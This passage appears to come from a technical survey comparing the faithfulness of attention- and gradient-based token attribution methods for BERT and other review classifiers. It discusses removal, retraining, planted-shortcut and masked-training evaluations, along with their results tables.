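| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 0.370 | 41.9% | 0.120 |
| α∇α | 6.9% | 0.359 | 28.7% | 0.127 |

In the earlier models, input times gradient had the wrong sign in about one case in eight. In the transformers, the sign was wrong half the time, slightly more often than with random scores. Attention times gradient also did worse in the transformers but still had the right sign in most cases.

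The two halves of the table cover different tasks. The earlier models include recurrent and convolutional networks on seven text data sets, including five-star Yelp, and two models that answer questions about images. The transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, were tested only on questions about images, so the item removed could be part of a picture. The rise from 12% to 50% may therefore come from the task as well as the architecture, and it is not a result for BERT on reviews.

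The comprehensiveness figures also can't be compared directly with Chrysostomou and Aletras's, because Liu and colleagues did not normalise them, used different removal rates, and averaged over three ways of removing an item. They also took attention from the last layer. In their transformers, attention times gradient scored slightly below attention alone, so its large lead on BERT does not hold for every transformer.

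Liu and colleagues tested the effect of depth by adding layers to their recurrent and convolutional networks and measuring the errors on Yelp and SST reviews. With more layers, almost every method had the wrong sign more often. This supports their view that depth is part of the problem, although a deeper recurrent network still differs from BERT in architecture.

On Yelp, attention alone had the wrong sign in 31% of cases, and attention times gradient in 2%. Using only the sign of the gradient gave 16%, and using only its size gave 15%. The size-only version still has no negative scores, so it can improve only by ranking a different word first, one that more often supports the prediction. The gradient therefore helps both to choose the top word and to show whether that word supports or opposes the prediction.

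If input times gradient also had the wrong sign half the time in BERT review classifiers, ranking words from highest to lowest score would put many words that oppose the label near the top. The effects of removing those top-ranked words would then partly cancel out, which would help explain why input times gradient performed so close to random on Yelp and Musical Instruments.

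## Combining attention and gradients across all layers

The attention score in the earlier BERT comparison probably came from a single layer, but BERT-base computes attention in all 12. Each of its 144 heads assigns one weight to every pair of positions, for a total of about 8.8 million weights in a 247-token review. One backward pass computes a gradient for each weight. Since 2021, several groups have proposed ways to turn these weights and gradients into one score per token. Their methods differ mainly in how they treat negative products of a weight and its gradient, and in how they combine the layers.

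### From 144 matrices to one score

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, use the simplest recipe, which is averaging. Let A^(lm) be the attention matrix of head m in layer l, and G^(lm) the matrix of the logit's gradients with respect to those weights. They replace negative gradients with zero and multiply each weight by its own gradient:

H^(lm)_ij = A^(lm)_ij × max(G^(lm)_ij, 0)

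The score of token i is then the average over L layers, M heads and N positions:

r_i = (1 / LMN) Σ_l Σ_m Σ_j H^(lm)_ij

Here A_ij is the attention that token i receives from position j. The sum has to use attention received because the weights each position gives out always add up to 1, so summing those would give every token the same attention score. A token ranks high if other positions attend to it and more attention to it would raise the logit. BERT's special tokens go to the bottom of the ranking.

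The gradient also removes attention weights that cannot affect the output. The label comes from the classification token, so in the last layer only the attention weights from that token can affect the logit. For a review of 247 tokens, these are 2,964 of the layer's 732,108 attention weights. Averaging raw attention over that layer also includes the other 99.6%.

### What zeroing discards

Barkan and colleagues zero the negative gradients because they found that many attention weights close to zero have negative gradients. When the weights are multiplied by their gradients and summed, the many small negative products can cancel out the few large positive ones. They ran two tests on two-class IMDB, one keeping the top 30% of tokens and masking the rest, and the other masking the top 20%. The F1 score on the full text was 0.957.

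| Ranking on IMDB | F1, top 30% kept | Fall in accuracy, top 20% masked |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.837 | 0.047 |
| Attention gradient, with sign | 0.715 | 0.031 |
| Attention gradient, positive part | 0.946 | 0.059 |
| Product, with sign | 0.743 | 0.052 |
| Product, positive part | 0.949 | 0.065 |

Zeroing raised the gradient's F1 score by 0.231, and multiplying by attention then added only 0.003.

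They also include a method called "Gradient" from *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, the closest in their comparison to plain gradient saliency. It scored 0.933 and 0.050, not far behind the positive product. But they say it requires training an additional model, so the comparison may not be like for like.

Zeroing the negative products removes evidence against the predicted class from the explanation. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive, and the products add up to 0.30 for "superb", −0.25 for "dull" and 0 for "the". If every product for "dull" is negative, zeroing gives "dull" the same score as "the", and a reader cannot see that "dull" counted against the positive label. A test that keeps only the top-ranked tokens does not penalise this, since leaving out "dull" helps to preserve that label. A second backward pass, from the negative logit, can recover the missing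 evidence.

Zeroing negative products before averaging over the heads can also make a token look important when it isn't. If a token's products are 0.4 in one head and −0.4 in another, their average is 0, but zeroing the −0.4 first gives 0.2.

Zero is a somewhat arbitrary cut-off, because two classifiers with identical predictions can have different entries zeroed. As in the one-layer derivation, adding the same vector to every vector a head combines, and correcting a later bias, leaves every prediction unchanged. But it shifts the gradients of all the attention weights from a given position by the same amount.

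The rule also works only if a higher output means more support for the label. Barkan and colleagues describe using the single logit of a two-class model. If this logit measures how positive a review is, its sign must be reversed for negative reviews. Otherwise, zeroing removes the evidence for the label instead of the evidence against it. Their description does not include this step.

### Following a word through the layers

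Averaging wrongly treats each position in each layer as if it still represented only its own word. For example, in the first layer of a small invented network, the position of "film" takes in information from "superb" with a positive product of 0.5 and from itself with 0.1. In the second layer, the classification token takes in information from the position of "film" with a product of 0.6, and nothing from the position of "superb". Most of what reaches the classification token therefore came from "superb".

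| Rule for combining the two layers | "superb" | "film" |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the products each position receives | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Multiply the products along each path | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Maximum flow | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| PageRank, input positions only | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| PageRank, all positions of a token | 0.21 | 0.55 |

Averaging ranks tokens in the same order as adding, so it puts "film" first. Multiplying along the paths puts "superb" first.

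*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) propagates relevance scores back from the output through attention layers and skip connections, using rules that keep total relevance the same from layer to layer. According to *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025), the method combines these scores with the attention gradients and joins the layers by rollout, which multiplies the layers' matrices. Later comparisons call the method TransAtt. Readers can easily confuse it with the method in *Generic Attention-Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021), which covers models with two kinds of input or with a decoder.

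Multiplying scores across layers has a weakness, because if one layer's scores are close to zero, so is the product. *AttCAT* (Qiang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with its own scores for the sentence "i do not like this movie", which BERT labelled negative. Adding the scores across layers gave "not" 0.72, while rollout, which multiplies them, gave every word practically zero.

Their method, AttCAT, includes the token's representation h as well as its attention weight:

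score_i = Σ_l α_i^l × (h_i^l · ∂f/∂h_i^l)

where α_i^l is the average over the heads. This is input times gradient, computed at the output of every layer and weighted by attention. The gradient is therefore with respect to the contextualised representations rather than the embeddings or the attention weights. Qiang and colleagues include the representations partly because attention weights miss what passes through the skip connections. They cite a finding that information in BERT goes through the skip connections three times as often as through attention.

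AttCAT keeps the sign of its scores. In the example, "like" got −0.37, which shows that it counted against the negative label. The scores shrink toward zero in the deeper layers, which Qiang and colleagues attribute to representations becoming more alike with depth. In the last layer, every word's score is zero simply because the classifier doesn't use the words' final vectors.

### Maximum flow

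*Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) treats the connections between layers as pipes. In its main variant, AGF, a connection's capacity is its positive product averaged over the heads. The method computes the largest flow that can pass from the output to the input and scores each token by the flow that reaches it. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest connection allows, so its strength doesn't shrink with each added layer. In the example, a flow of 0.6 enters the position of "film", from which 0.5 continues to "superb" and 0.1 to "film".

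The largest flow is often not unique. If both connections in the first layer had a capacity of 0.5, "superb" could receive anything between 0.1 and 0.5, with the rest of the 0.6 going to "film". Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty that becomes very large as the flow through a connection approaches its limits, which leaves a single solution. In this example, each word would receive 0.3.

They then prove that the scores are Shapley values, a way of dividing a total fairly among the members of a group. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because they define the value of a set of tokens as the sum of those tokens' flows, which makes each token's fair share its own flow by definition. The proof doesn't address how the prediction would change if a token were removed.

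### PageRank

The 2026 method PR-XAI uses PageRank, an algorithm originally developed for ranking web pages. Azarkhalili and colleagues test three inputs, which are the same ones that the maximum-flow method uses. For each layer, with the mean taken over its heads, they are

PR-A: mean(A)

PR-G: mean(max(∇A, 0))

PR-AG: mean(max(A ∘ ∇A, 0))

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. Each token has 13 nodes in a graph, one at the input and one after each layer. An imaginary walker moves between nodes in neighbouring layers, choosing a connection with a probability proportional to its weight. At each step there is a 15% chance that the walker jumps to a random node instead. The long-run share of time x at each node satisfies

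x = 0.85 P x + 0.15 v

where P contains the probabilities of moving along the connections and v gives every node an equal chance of being the target of a jump.

Azarkhalili and colleagues argue that the walk captures indirect effects over paths of any length, but their algorithm gives each connection the same weight in both directions. Without the jumps, a walk on such a graph would spend time at each node in proportion to the total weight of that node's connections. Each node's score would then just be a sum of the products on its connections, so PR-XAI may resemble averaging more than its description suggests.

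They also don't specify how to get a single score from a token's 13 node scores. This choice can change which token ranks first. In the invented example, "superb" ranks first if only the input nodes are used, but "film" does if all 13 scores are added for each token.

PR-XAI needs more computation than averaging because its graph is large, with 3,211 nodes for a review of 247 tokens. On short SST-2 sentences, the reported average runtimes were 4.9 seconds for PR-AG, 3.9 for averaged attention times gradient and 0.9 for raw attention. The method doesn't yet work for decoder models. Azarkhalili and colleagues expect that the one-way attention in these models would give later tokens too much of the score.

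### The comparison on Amazon, Yelp and IMDB

Azarkhalili and colleagues compared PR-XAI with 13 other methods on SST-2, Yelp, Amazon, IMDB and the news data set AG News. They used a separate BERT-base classifier for each data set and 5,000 random test reviews from each of the three review sets, which all have two classes. They averaged the results over the nine masking rates from 10% to 90%. A higher AOPC and a lower log-odds score are better.

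The method names in this comparison are misleading. "Grads" is the gradient with respect to the last layer's attention weights, not plain gradient saliency. That definition comes from Qiang and colleagues, whose code Azarkhalili and colleagues used for this method. "AttGrads" is attention times gradient over all layers, following Barkan and colleagues. PartialLRP applies relevance propagation only in the last layer. The figures for AGF come from the earlier maximum-flow paper.

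| Method | Amazon, AOPC | Amazon, log-odds | Yelp, AOPC | Yelp, log-odds | IMDB, AOPC | IMDB, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.353 | −1.593 | 0.383 | −1.985 | 0.329 | −1.393 |
| Attention gradient, last layer (Grads) | 0.405 | −1.793 | 0.412 | −1.994 | 0.324 | −1.271 |
| Attention times gradient (AttGrads) | 0.419 | −1.918 | 0.423 | −1.978 | 0.337 | −1.226 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.434 | −2.024 | 0.409 | −1.924 | 0.350 | −1.443 |
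| PartialLRP | 0.384 | −1.945 | 0.443 | −2.018 | 0.323 | −1.321 |
| AttCAT | 0.427 | −2.041 | 0.431 | −2.134 | 0.371 | −1.642 |
| PR-A | 0.387 | −1.761 | 0.394 | −1.965 | 0.361 | −1.428 |
| PR-G | 0.413 | −2.023 | 0.406 | −1.997 | 0.355 | −1.247 |
| PR-AG | 0.443 | −2.110 | 0.437 | −2.027 | 0.380 | −1.725 |
| Maximum flow (AGF) | 0.439 | −2.103 | 0.429 | −1.982 | 0.498 | −1.849 |

Attention times gradient had a higher AOPC than raw attention on all three review sets, but on IMDB the difference was only 0.008, and its log-odds score there was worse. Integrated gradients did better than attention times gradient on Amazon and IMDB, but in the earlier BERT comparison, attention times gradient had twice the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients on IMDB. The two comparisons differ in which layers they use, how they remove tokens, how many they remove and whether they normalise the scores, so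 it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

PR-AG beat AttGrads by 0.014 to 0.043 in AOPC. Both start from attention times gradient, so this comparison is the table's best indication of how much PageRank adds over averaging. PR-AG's lead over AttCAT was smaller, between 0.006 and 0.016. On SST-2, PR-AG scored 0.412, integrated gradients 0.401 and AttGrads 0.367. On AG News, they scored 0.402, 0.393 and 0.348, respectively.

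The comparison does not include a random ranking as a baseline. Seven of the nine rates mask at least 30% of a review, and masking that much probably removes a lot of evidence even if the ranking is poor. The scores of 0.33 and 0.38 may therefore both be well above chance, or the lower one may be close to chance.

The methods differ more clearly when the lowest-ranked tokens are masked, a test in which a smaller fall in probability is better. On IMDB, the average fall was 0.012 with PR-AG, 0.026 with integrated gradients, 0.088 with AttGrads and 0.151 with raw attention. Even at the higher masking rates, the tokens PR-AG ranked highest were evidently enough to keep most predictions nearly unchanged. On Amazon, AttGrads did no better than raw attention, with an average fall of 0.135 against 0.129.

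PR-AG's advantage over AttCAT seems to grow with the length of the text. On 2,000 IMDB reviews classified by ModernBERT, a newer model, its lead in AOPC was 0.011 on the shortest reviews and 0.031 on the full sample. But AttCAT was slightly better by log-odds on the shorter reviews.

In another test, Azarkhalili and colleagues added 50 to 100 tokens of neutral text before and after each review. PR-AG kept 78% of the tokens it had originally ranked in the top tenth, compared with 67% for raw attention and AttCAT. The test measures stability rather than faithfulness, because the added text may have changed which words the classifier used.

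### New methods tested by their inventors

PR-XAI tests its own method, and its choice of baselines affected the result. Its table leaves out AGF, the maximum-flow method that two of the same researchers had published the year before. Adding AGF would have been simple, because the two papers report figures identical to three decimals on these data sets for the 11 baselines they share. AGF does much better than PR-AG on IMDB, with an AOPC of 0.498 against 0.380, and also does better on SST-2, with 0.427 against 0.412. PR-AG is slightly ahead on Amazon, Yelp and AG News.

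AttCAT's AOPC lead over raw attention is 0.042 in the PR-XAI comparison but much larger in its own paper. Qiang and colleagues report an AOPC of 0.528 for AttCAT on IMDB and 0.298 for raw attention, a lead of 0.230. They used 2,000 reviews per data set and, for AOPC, deleted tokens instead of masking them.

Even the ranking of raw attention and attention times gradient differs between the two papers. On Amazon, Qiang and colleagues found a higher AOPC for raw attention (0.384) than for attention times gradient (0.346), although attention times gradient had the better log-odds score. Azarkhalili and colleagues used their code for both methods and got 0.353 for raw attention and 0.419 for attention times gradient. A difference of a few hundredths in such a table is therefore weak evidence that one method is more faithful.

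Contrast-CAT extends AttCAT by subtracting a reference from each representation before multiplying by the gradient. The reference comes from a training text to which the model gives the explained class a very low score, so features that both texts share cancel out. On BERT and the same three review sets plus SST-2, Han and colleagues report an AOPC that is on average 1.30 times that of the strongest competitor. The method makes maps with 30 references for each class, deletes each map's top-ranked tokens, and keeps only the maps for which this greatly lowers the probability. This selection is legitimate, but the evaluation also removes top-ranked tokens and the other methods had no such selection, so part of the lead may come from the selection rather than the subtraction.

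### Why PR-XAI does not lead on Yelp

On Yelp, PartialLRP had the highest AOPC (0.443, against 0.437 for PR-AG), and AttCAT had the best log-odds score. Azarkhalili and colleagues suggest this might be because Yelp reviews often mix praise and criticism, as when the food is fantastic but the service is poor, contain many strong modifiers, such as "absolutely amazing", and use words specific to the trade, such as "overpriced" and "authentic". The maximum-flow paper offers a different explanation for its own weak result on Yelp: conversational language, slang and typing errors.

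Neither paper tests its explanation. Film reviews also mix praise and criticism, yet PR-AG did better than PartialLRP on IMDB. On Yelp reviews, the best method also depended on the classifier. AttCAT had the highest AOPC for DistilBERT, and PR-AG had the highest for RoBERTa, at 0.427 against 0.423 for the next best method. If the language of the reviews were the main cause, PR-AG should have trailed on all three classifiers.

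In the test on masked Yelp reviews, a lower F1 score is better, so AttGrads (0.91) did worse than PR-AG (0.64) and raw attention (0.68). Azarkhalili and colleagues nevertheless cite the high AttGrads score as a sign that direct gradient information works well there. These classification results may also contain an error, since raw attention and the last-layer attention gradient have identical values on all four measures for all three review sets.

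PartialLRP's narrow lead is also a weak reason to prefer it. Qiang and colleagues compared each method's token rankings for different classes and found a correlation of 0.952 for PartialLRP on Yelp. PartialLRP highlights nearly the same words for "positive" as for "negative", so its high AOPC doesn't show that it distinguishes evidence for the label from evidence against it.

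## Tests by retraining and by planted words

When words are erased from a review, the prediction may change only because the classifier was not trained on such damaged text. One way to avoid this is to train a new classifier on the damaged reviews. Another is to plant words of known importance in the reviews, and a third is to train the classifier from the start to handle masked text. Researchers have used all three approaches to test plain gradient saliency, but on film reviews rather than Amazon or Yelp reviews. The main removal comparison for BERT on reviews did not include plain gradient saliency.

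### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed retraining as a test for image explanations. It has five steps:

1. Train a classifier and score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-scored share of each image, such as 10%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
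4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat this for larger shares and for a random ranking.

If a ranking is faithful, the new classifier should be less accurate than one trained on randomly altered images. The altered test images are no longer unusual, because the new classifier was trained on images altered in the same way.

Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced an existing classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, from 76.68% to 0.5%. A classifier retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the original drop occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar to the classifier, not because information was lost. In the retraining test, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking of the pixels.

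### Why redundant words require recursion

Retraining can make a faithful explanation look poor when several words in a review point to the same label. Suppose a review reads "a superb film, I loved it" and the classifier relies only on "superb". A faithful explanation ranks "superb" first and may rank "loved" last. But a new classifier trained with "superb" masked can learn to use "loved" instead, so its accuracy hardly falls. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when accuracy stays high, the cause may be either a poor ranking or redundancy in the data.

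Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) address this in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* by recomputing the scores. They mask the highest-scoring 10% of tokens in each review, train a new classifier, score the remaining tokens with it, mask another 10%, and continue until every token is masked. In the example, "loved" should move to the top of the ranking in the second round. They use a mask token instead of deleting words, which keeps each review the same length.

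They tested the procedure on an artificial task with 16 features, of which four carry the same information and the rest are irrelevant. With a linear model's weights as importance scores, the recursive version gave the same results as removing the features in the correct order, but the original version did not.

Their summary score compares a ranking with random masking:

score = (R − M) / (R − E)

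R is the average performance under random masking, M is the average under the ranking being tested, and E is the performance with everything masked. If R is 0.75, M is 0.65 and E is 0.33, the score is 0.10 / 0.42, or 24%. A random ranking scores about zero, and a negative score means the ranking did worse than random.

### Retraining results on film reviews

Madsen and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base and a recurrent network with one attention layer, training each five times. The table gives their scores as percentages for two-class IMDB and a two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST).

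| Method | IMDB, recurrent | IMDB, RoBERTa | SST, recurrent | SST, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 29.8 | not tested | 15.7 | not tested |
| Gradient | 3.1 | 25.4 | 7.6 | 26.1 |
| Input times gradient | 28.4 | 16.9 | 28.0 | 18.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.5 | 35.1 | 37.8 | 32.9 |

The ranking of the two simpler gradient methods depends on the model. In the recurrent network, the gradient's score on IMDB was statistically indistinguishable from random, while input times gradient did well. In RoBERTa, the gradient did better than input times gradient on both data sets, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

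"Gradient" has yet another meaning here. Madsen and colleagues represent each word as a list with one entry per vocabulary word, as Denil and colleagues did, and take the gradient with respect to that list. Its entry for vocabulary word v is g·e_v, where g is the usual embedding gradient and e_v is the embedding of v. The token's score is the L2 length of the whole list:

√(Σ_v (g·e_v)²)

This measures sensitivity in the directions that the vocabulary's embeddings occupy, so it can rank tokens differently than the length of g does. Input times gradient is still the ordinary dot product.

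Attention did about as well as input times gradient on IMDB but much worse on SST. Madsen and colleagues conclude that attention can be faithful, contrary to much of the earlier literature. They did not test attention in RoBERTa, which has no single attention score per token. They also left out attention times gradient, so their results can't confirm its large lead in the removal tests on BERT.

Madsen and colleagues consider integrated gradients rarely worth the computation, which is about 50 times that of a single gradient. Integrated gradients had the highest score in all four columns of the table, so their advice is based largely on other tasks. But its lead for the recurrent network on IMDB depends on how many tokens are masked at each step. Masking 10% at a time removes about 18 words from an average review. When they instead masked one token at a time, up to ten tokens, integrated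 gradients was clearly the worst method for this network on IMDB. It may therefore be poor at finding the few most important words but good at ranking the rest.

The retraining test can also leak the label. Madsen and colleagues computed the gradient scores for the correct class, so masking by those scores might hide "dull" in negative reviews but leave it in positive ones, such as a review that calls a film "never dull". The new classifier can then learn that a visible "dull" means a positive review. Madsen and colleagues say this leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. The network computes its attention weights without the correct label, so masking by attention doesn't leak the label directly, which may give attention an advantage.

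### The retrained model is a different model

A more basic objection is that the explanations come from one classifier while the accuracy is measured on another, retrained one. Hooker and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. According to *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, retraining mostly indicates how well a method finds the key features of the data set.

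Suppose a classifier relies on the "8/10" that some film reviewers include, and an explanation highlights it. A new classifier trained without the numbers can use the reviewers' opinions instead, so the explanation scores low even though it is correct. In the recursive test, later explanations will highlight the opinion words, but they describe a different classifier. A ranking that takes opinion words from a dictionary would score well even if the original classifier had ignored them, because masking those words makes the task harder for any new classifier.

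Madsen and colleagues therefore say their result measures a model architecture, not a particular trained model. The result can help readers choose a method to try on recurrent networks or RoBERTa, but it can't show whether the heat-map for a deployed classifier is faithful.

More recently, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, with a later version presented at a 2026 workshop) reported a persistent "blurriness bias" in the retraining test and recommended using the test more cautiously. Image heat-maps can be blurry, but blurriness has no obvious equivalent in a ranking of words, so it is unclear how much this bias affects the results for reviews.

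### Planting words that decide the label

If researchers know which words a classifier relies on, they can check an explanation directly. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues make this possible by adding artificial tokens to the vocabulary and inserting them into copies of real reviews. They label each copy according to the tokens, regardless of the review's content, and add the copies to the training data, making it 20% larger.

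They use three rules. In the simplest, one token means "negative" and another means "positive". In the second, those tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present. In the third, every altered review contains the same two tokens, and their order determines the label. For the rules that need two tokens, they also insert single tokens into some ordinary reviews without changing the label, so that one token alone isn't enough to predict the label.

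The two-token rules resemble a real problem with IMDB, where a classifier can learn to use ratings such as "3 out of 10". The number 3 alone doesn't indicate a negative review, and neither do the same words in a different order.

Bastings and colleagues then checked that the classifiers had learned the rule. On a test set in which every review contains planted tokens, their BERT and recurrent classifiers reached at least 99.7% accuracy. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews had chance accuracy of 50%, so nothing else in those reviews predicted the label. Training with planted tokens lowered accuracy on ordinary film reviews by at most 0.6 percentage points.

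An explanation should therefore rank the planted tokens first. The main measure, precision, is the share of planted tokens among the top-ranked token for the first rule, or the top two for the others. A second measure is how far down the ranking one must go to find all the planted tokens.

### Which gradient scores found the planted words

The table gives precision on IMDB. The integrated gradients results use the logit and 1,000 steps. The neutral-token baseline is the mask token for BERT and the unknown-word token for the recurrent network. The LIME results use 3,000 altered copies of each review.

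| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | Recurrent, one token | Recurrent, token in context | Recurrent, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length (L2) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Input times gradient | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
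| Integrated gradients, neutral-token baseline | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

For BERT, plain gradient saliency was clearly the best method. It did even better on the short sentences of SST-2, with a precision of at least 0.99 for every rule. The L1 and L2 lengths gave the same results, but averaging the components of the same gradient lowered precision on IMDB from 0.99 to 0.41 for a single token. Testing only the mean would therefore wrongly suggest that BERT's gradients are a poor guide to the planted words. Bastings and colleagues think *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* found single planted tokens in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time because it used the mean.

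In the recurrent network, ranking tokens by the gradient's length usually found only one of the two tokens. For the ordered pair on IMDB, finding both meant going down to rank 50 on average. Input times gradient did better on that rule but found only about a third of the tokens when one depended on another. A test with single tokens would not have revealed these failures, because both methods scored perfectly on it.

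The ranks also show how input times gradient fails in BERT. It put the single planted token first in 59% of IMDB reviews, yet the token's average rank was 106, so its average rank in the other 41% must have been about 257. Ranking the recurrent network's tokens at random gave the planted token an average rank of 120, which implies about 240 tokens per review. BERT splits some words into several pieces, so its reviews have more tokens, but a rank of 257 is still close to the bottom. Input times gradient evidently gave the planted token a large score in most reviews, but often with the wrong sign, as Liu and colleagues found for transformers that answer questions about images.

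In BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline matched input times gradient to two decimals on every data set, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. Layer normalisation probably explains this. If the input x is the full vector that BERT normalises before its first layer, the gradient keeps its direction at each step towards the zero baseline and grows by the same factor for every token, so both methods rank the tokens in the same order. In that case, input times gradient might do better if x were each token's own vector instead.

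All these results come from one training run per classifier. Bastings and colleagues did not test attention weights, although their recurrent network has an attention layer.

### From planted words to ordinary opinions

Unlike most opinion words, a planted token determines the label, alone or with one other token, regardless of the rest of the review. The planted-word test therefore lacks the redundancy that can shrink the gradients of ordinary opinion words, so a method could pass it and still miss the main evidence in a long review.

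Because the planted tokens always support the label, the test also doesn't penalise unsigned scores such as gradient length, which treat support and opposition alike. Bastings and colleagues show an ordinary SST-2 sentence in which gradient length for BERT gives "eastwood" the highest score, while input times gradient and LIME give it the lowest. A developer could not tell from these maps whether the name counted for or against the label.

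Layer normalisation may also give new tokens larger gradients. It makes the output more sensitive to changes in short vectors than in long ones, because the same small change alters a short vector's direction more. If the planted tokens' embeddings were shorter than those of ordinary words, their gradients would be larger for that reason alone.

Madsen and colleagues consider planted words the most valid of the alternatives to retraining they review, but warn that a model may behave very differently on texts without them. Bastings and colleagues make a similarly limited recommendation, which is to use the gradient's L2 length with BERT to check whether a simple combination of tokens determines the label. This method suits a developer looking for numeric ratings in IMDB reviews, but gives much weaker evidence about how the classifier weighs praise against criticism.

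### Training a model to accept masked text

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid both planted words and retraining by changing how they fine-tune the classifier. They leave half of the examples in each training batch intact. For each of the others, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% at random and mask that share of the tokens. Hase and colleagues had used a similar method with a fixed number of masked tokens, but an erasure test needs a model that can handle any number of them.

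Across 16 data sets, the extra masking did not lower average performance on intact texts, though training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. When every token was masked, classifiers fine-tuned in the usual way did worse than always guessing the most common class, while those trained with the extra masking did about as well as that guess.

Madsen and colleagues also compared the classifiers' internal representations of masked test texts with those of randomly masked validation texts. Only the specially trained classifiers consistently showed no statistically significant difference. This doesn't prove that the masked texts are normal inputs for these classifiers, because a statistical test can miss a difference.

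They then masked the top 10% of tokens, recomputed the scores and repeated the process, this time on a single classifier without retraining. The table gives the same summary score as before, in per cent, for RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large. They again took the gradient over the vocabulary list, but here measured its size by the L1 norm.

| Method | IMDB, base | IMDB, large | SST-2, base | SST-2, large |
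|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length (L1) | 47.8 | 28.9 | 40.3 | 32.0 |
| Input times gradient, with sign | −6.2 | −6.4 | −12.2 | −11.4 |
| Input times gradient, absolute | 24.7 | 16.3 | 23.5 | 18.0 |
| Integrated gradients, with sign | 77.3 | 114.2 | 105.6 | 133.1 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 35.4 | 40.3 | 45.3 | 51.6 |
| Leave-one-out, with sign | 130.7 | 130.1 | 171.3 | 164.0 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 39.8 | 35.5 | 54.9 | 57.1 |

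Scores can exceed 100% because removing only supporting words leaves the opposing words in place, so the classifier predicts the wrong label and does worse than it would with no text. An unsigned ranking mixes both kinds of words and can't produce this effect, so comparing it with other unsigned rankings is fairer.

Among the unsigned rankings, gradient length beat input times gradient in every column and had the highest score for RoBERTa-base on IMDB. It is therefore a reasonable guide to how much words matter in ordinary film reviews, as well as to planted tokens. But signed integrated gradients did far better, so a developer who needs to know which words support the label has a reason to do the extra computation.

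Signed input times gradient did worse than random in all four columns, while its absolute value did better. The planted-word test on BERT showed the same pattern, and here the method did use each token's own vector. In these transformers, the size of the score carries some information about importance, but its sign is unreliable.

The good results for signed integrated gradients conflict with the earlier BERT comparisons, where the method did little better than random on IMDB, or even worse than random. Madsen and colleagues suspect that the masked training made the gradients more reliable. They consider the test invalid after ordinary fine-tuning, so they did not measure how the same methods do in that case. Recomputing the scores after each removal may also have helped.

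Recomputation probably helped leave-one-out most, because masking one of two redundant words raises the other's score in the next round. Leave-one-out also has an advantage because it masks tokens the same way the test does. A user who sees only one heat-map doesn't benefit from later rounds, so these scores may overstate how faithful that heat-map is.

Unlike retraining, this test measures the classifier that the explanation is about. But a developer has to plan for it before fine-tuning, so it can't be used to check explanations of a review classifier already in service unless the developer replaces that classifier with a newly trained one.

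## Results for large language models

A language model can classify reviews without fine-tuning because its prompt defines the task. It usually has not been trained on masked reviews, so removing words without confusing it is again a problem.

A large language model gives the label as its next token, so the explanation concerns the logit of an answer such as "Positive". Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that an encoder such as BERT needs one heat-map per text, while a decoder needs one for each token it generates. A one-token answer therefore still needs only one heat-map. But if the model writes a sentence of reasoning first, that sentence becomes part of the input for the label, and its words can receive much of the attribution score.

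Each position also attends only to itself and earlier positions, so averaging attention across positions can favour early tokens. If every position in a 250-token prompt spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, the first token receives a total of 6.1 and the last only 0.004. Using only the attention from the last position, where the model computes the answer, avoids this bias.

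Attribution methods can assign importance to the prompt's instructions as well as to the review. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan tell the model to respond only with "Positive" or "Negative". If a test removes this instruction, the answer may change because the prompt no longer specifies the task.

### Fifty random selections per review

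In ICE, a preprint from March 2026, Basu and Chakraborty keep the top-ranked 20% of a text's tokens and remove the rest. They use the formula for normalised sufficiency, without clipping the result, to measure how much of the prediction survives. The formula's empty input is the instruction with no review. They repeat the calculation for 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the explanation beats, so an uninformative ranking should get about 50%.

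Their example is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model labels positive with a probability of 0.78. Attention selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". The probability is 0.72 when only these two words are kept and 0.50 for an empty review, so the score is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. If this score is higher than those of 46 of the 50 random selections, the win rate is 92%.

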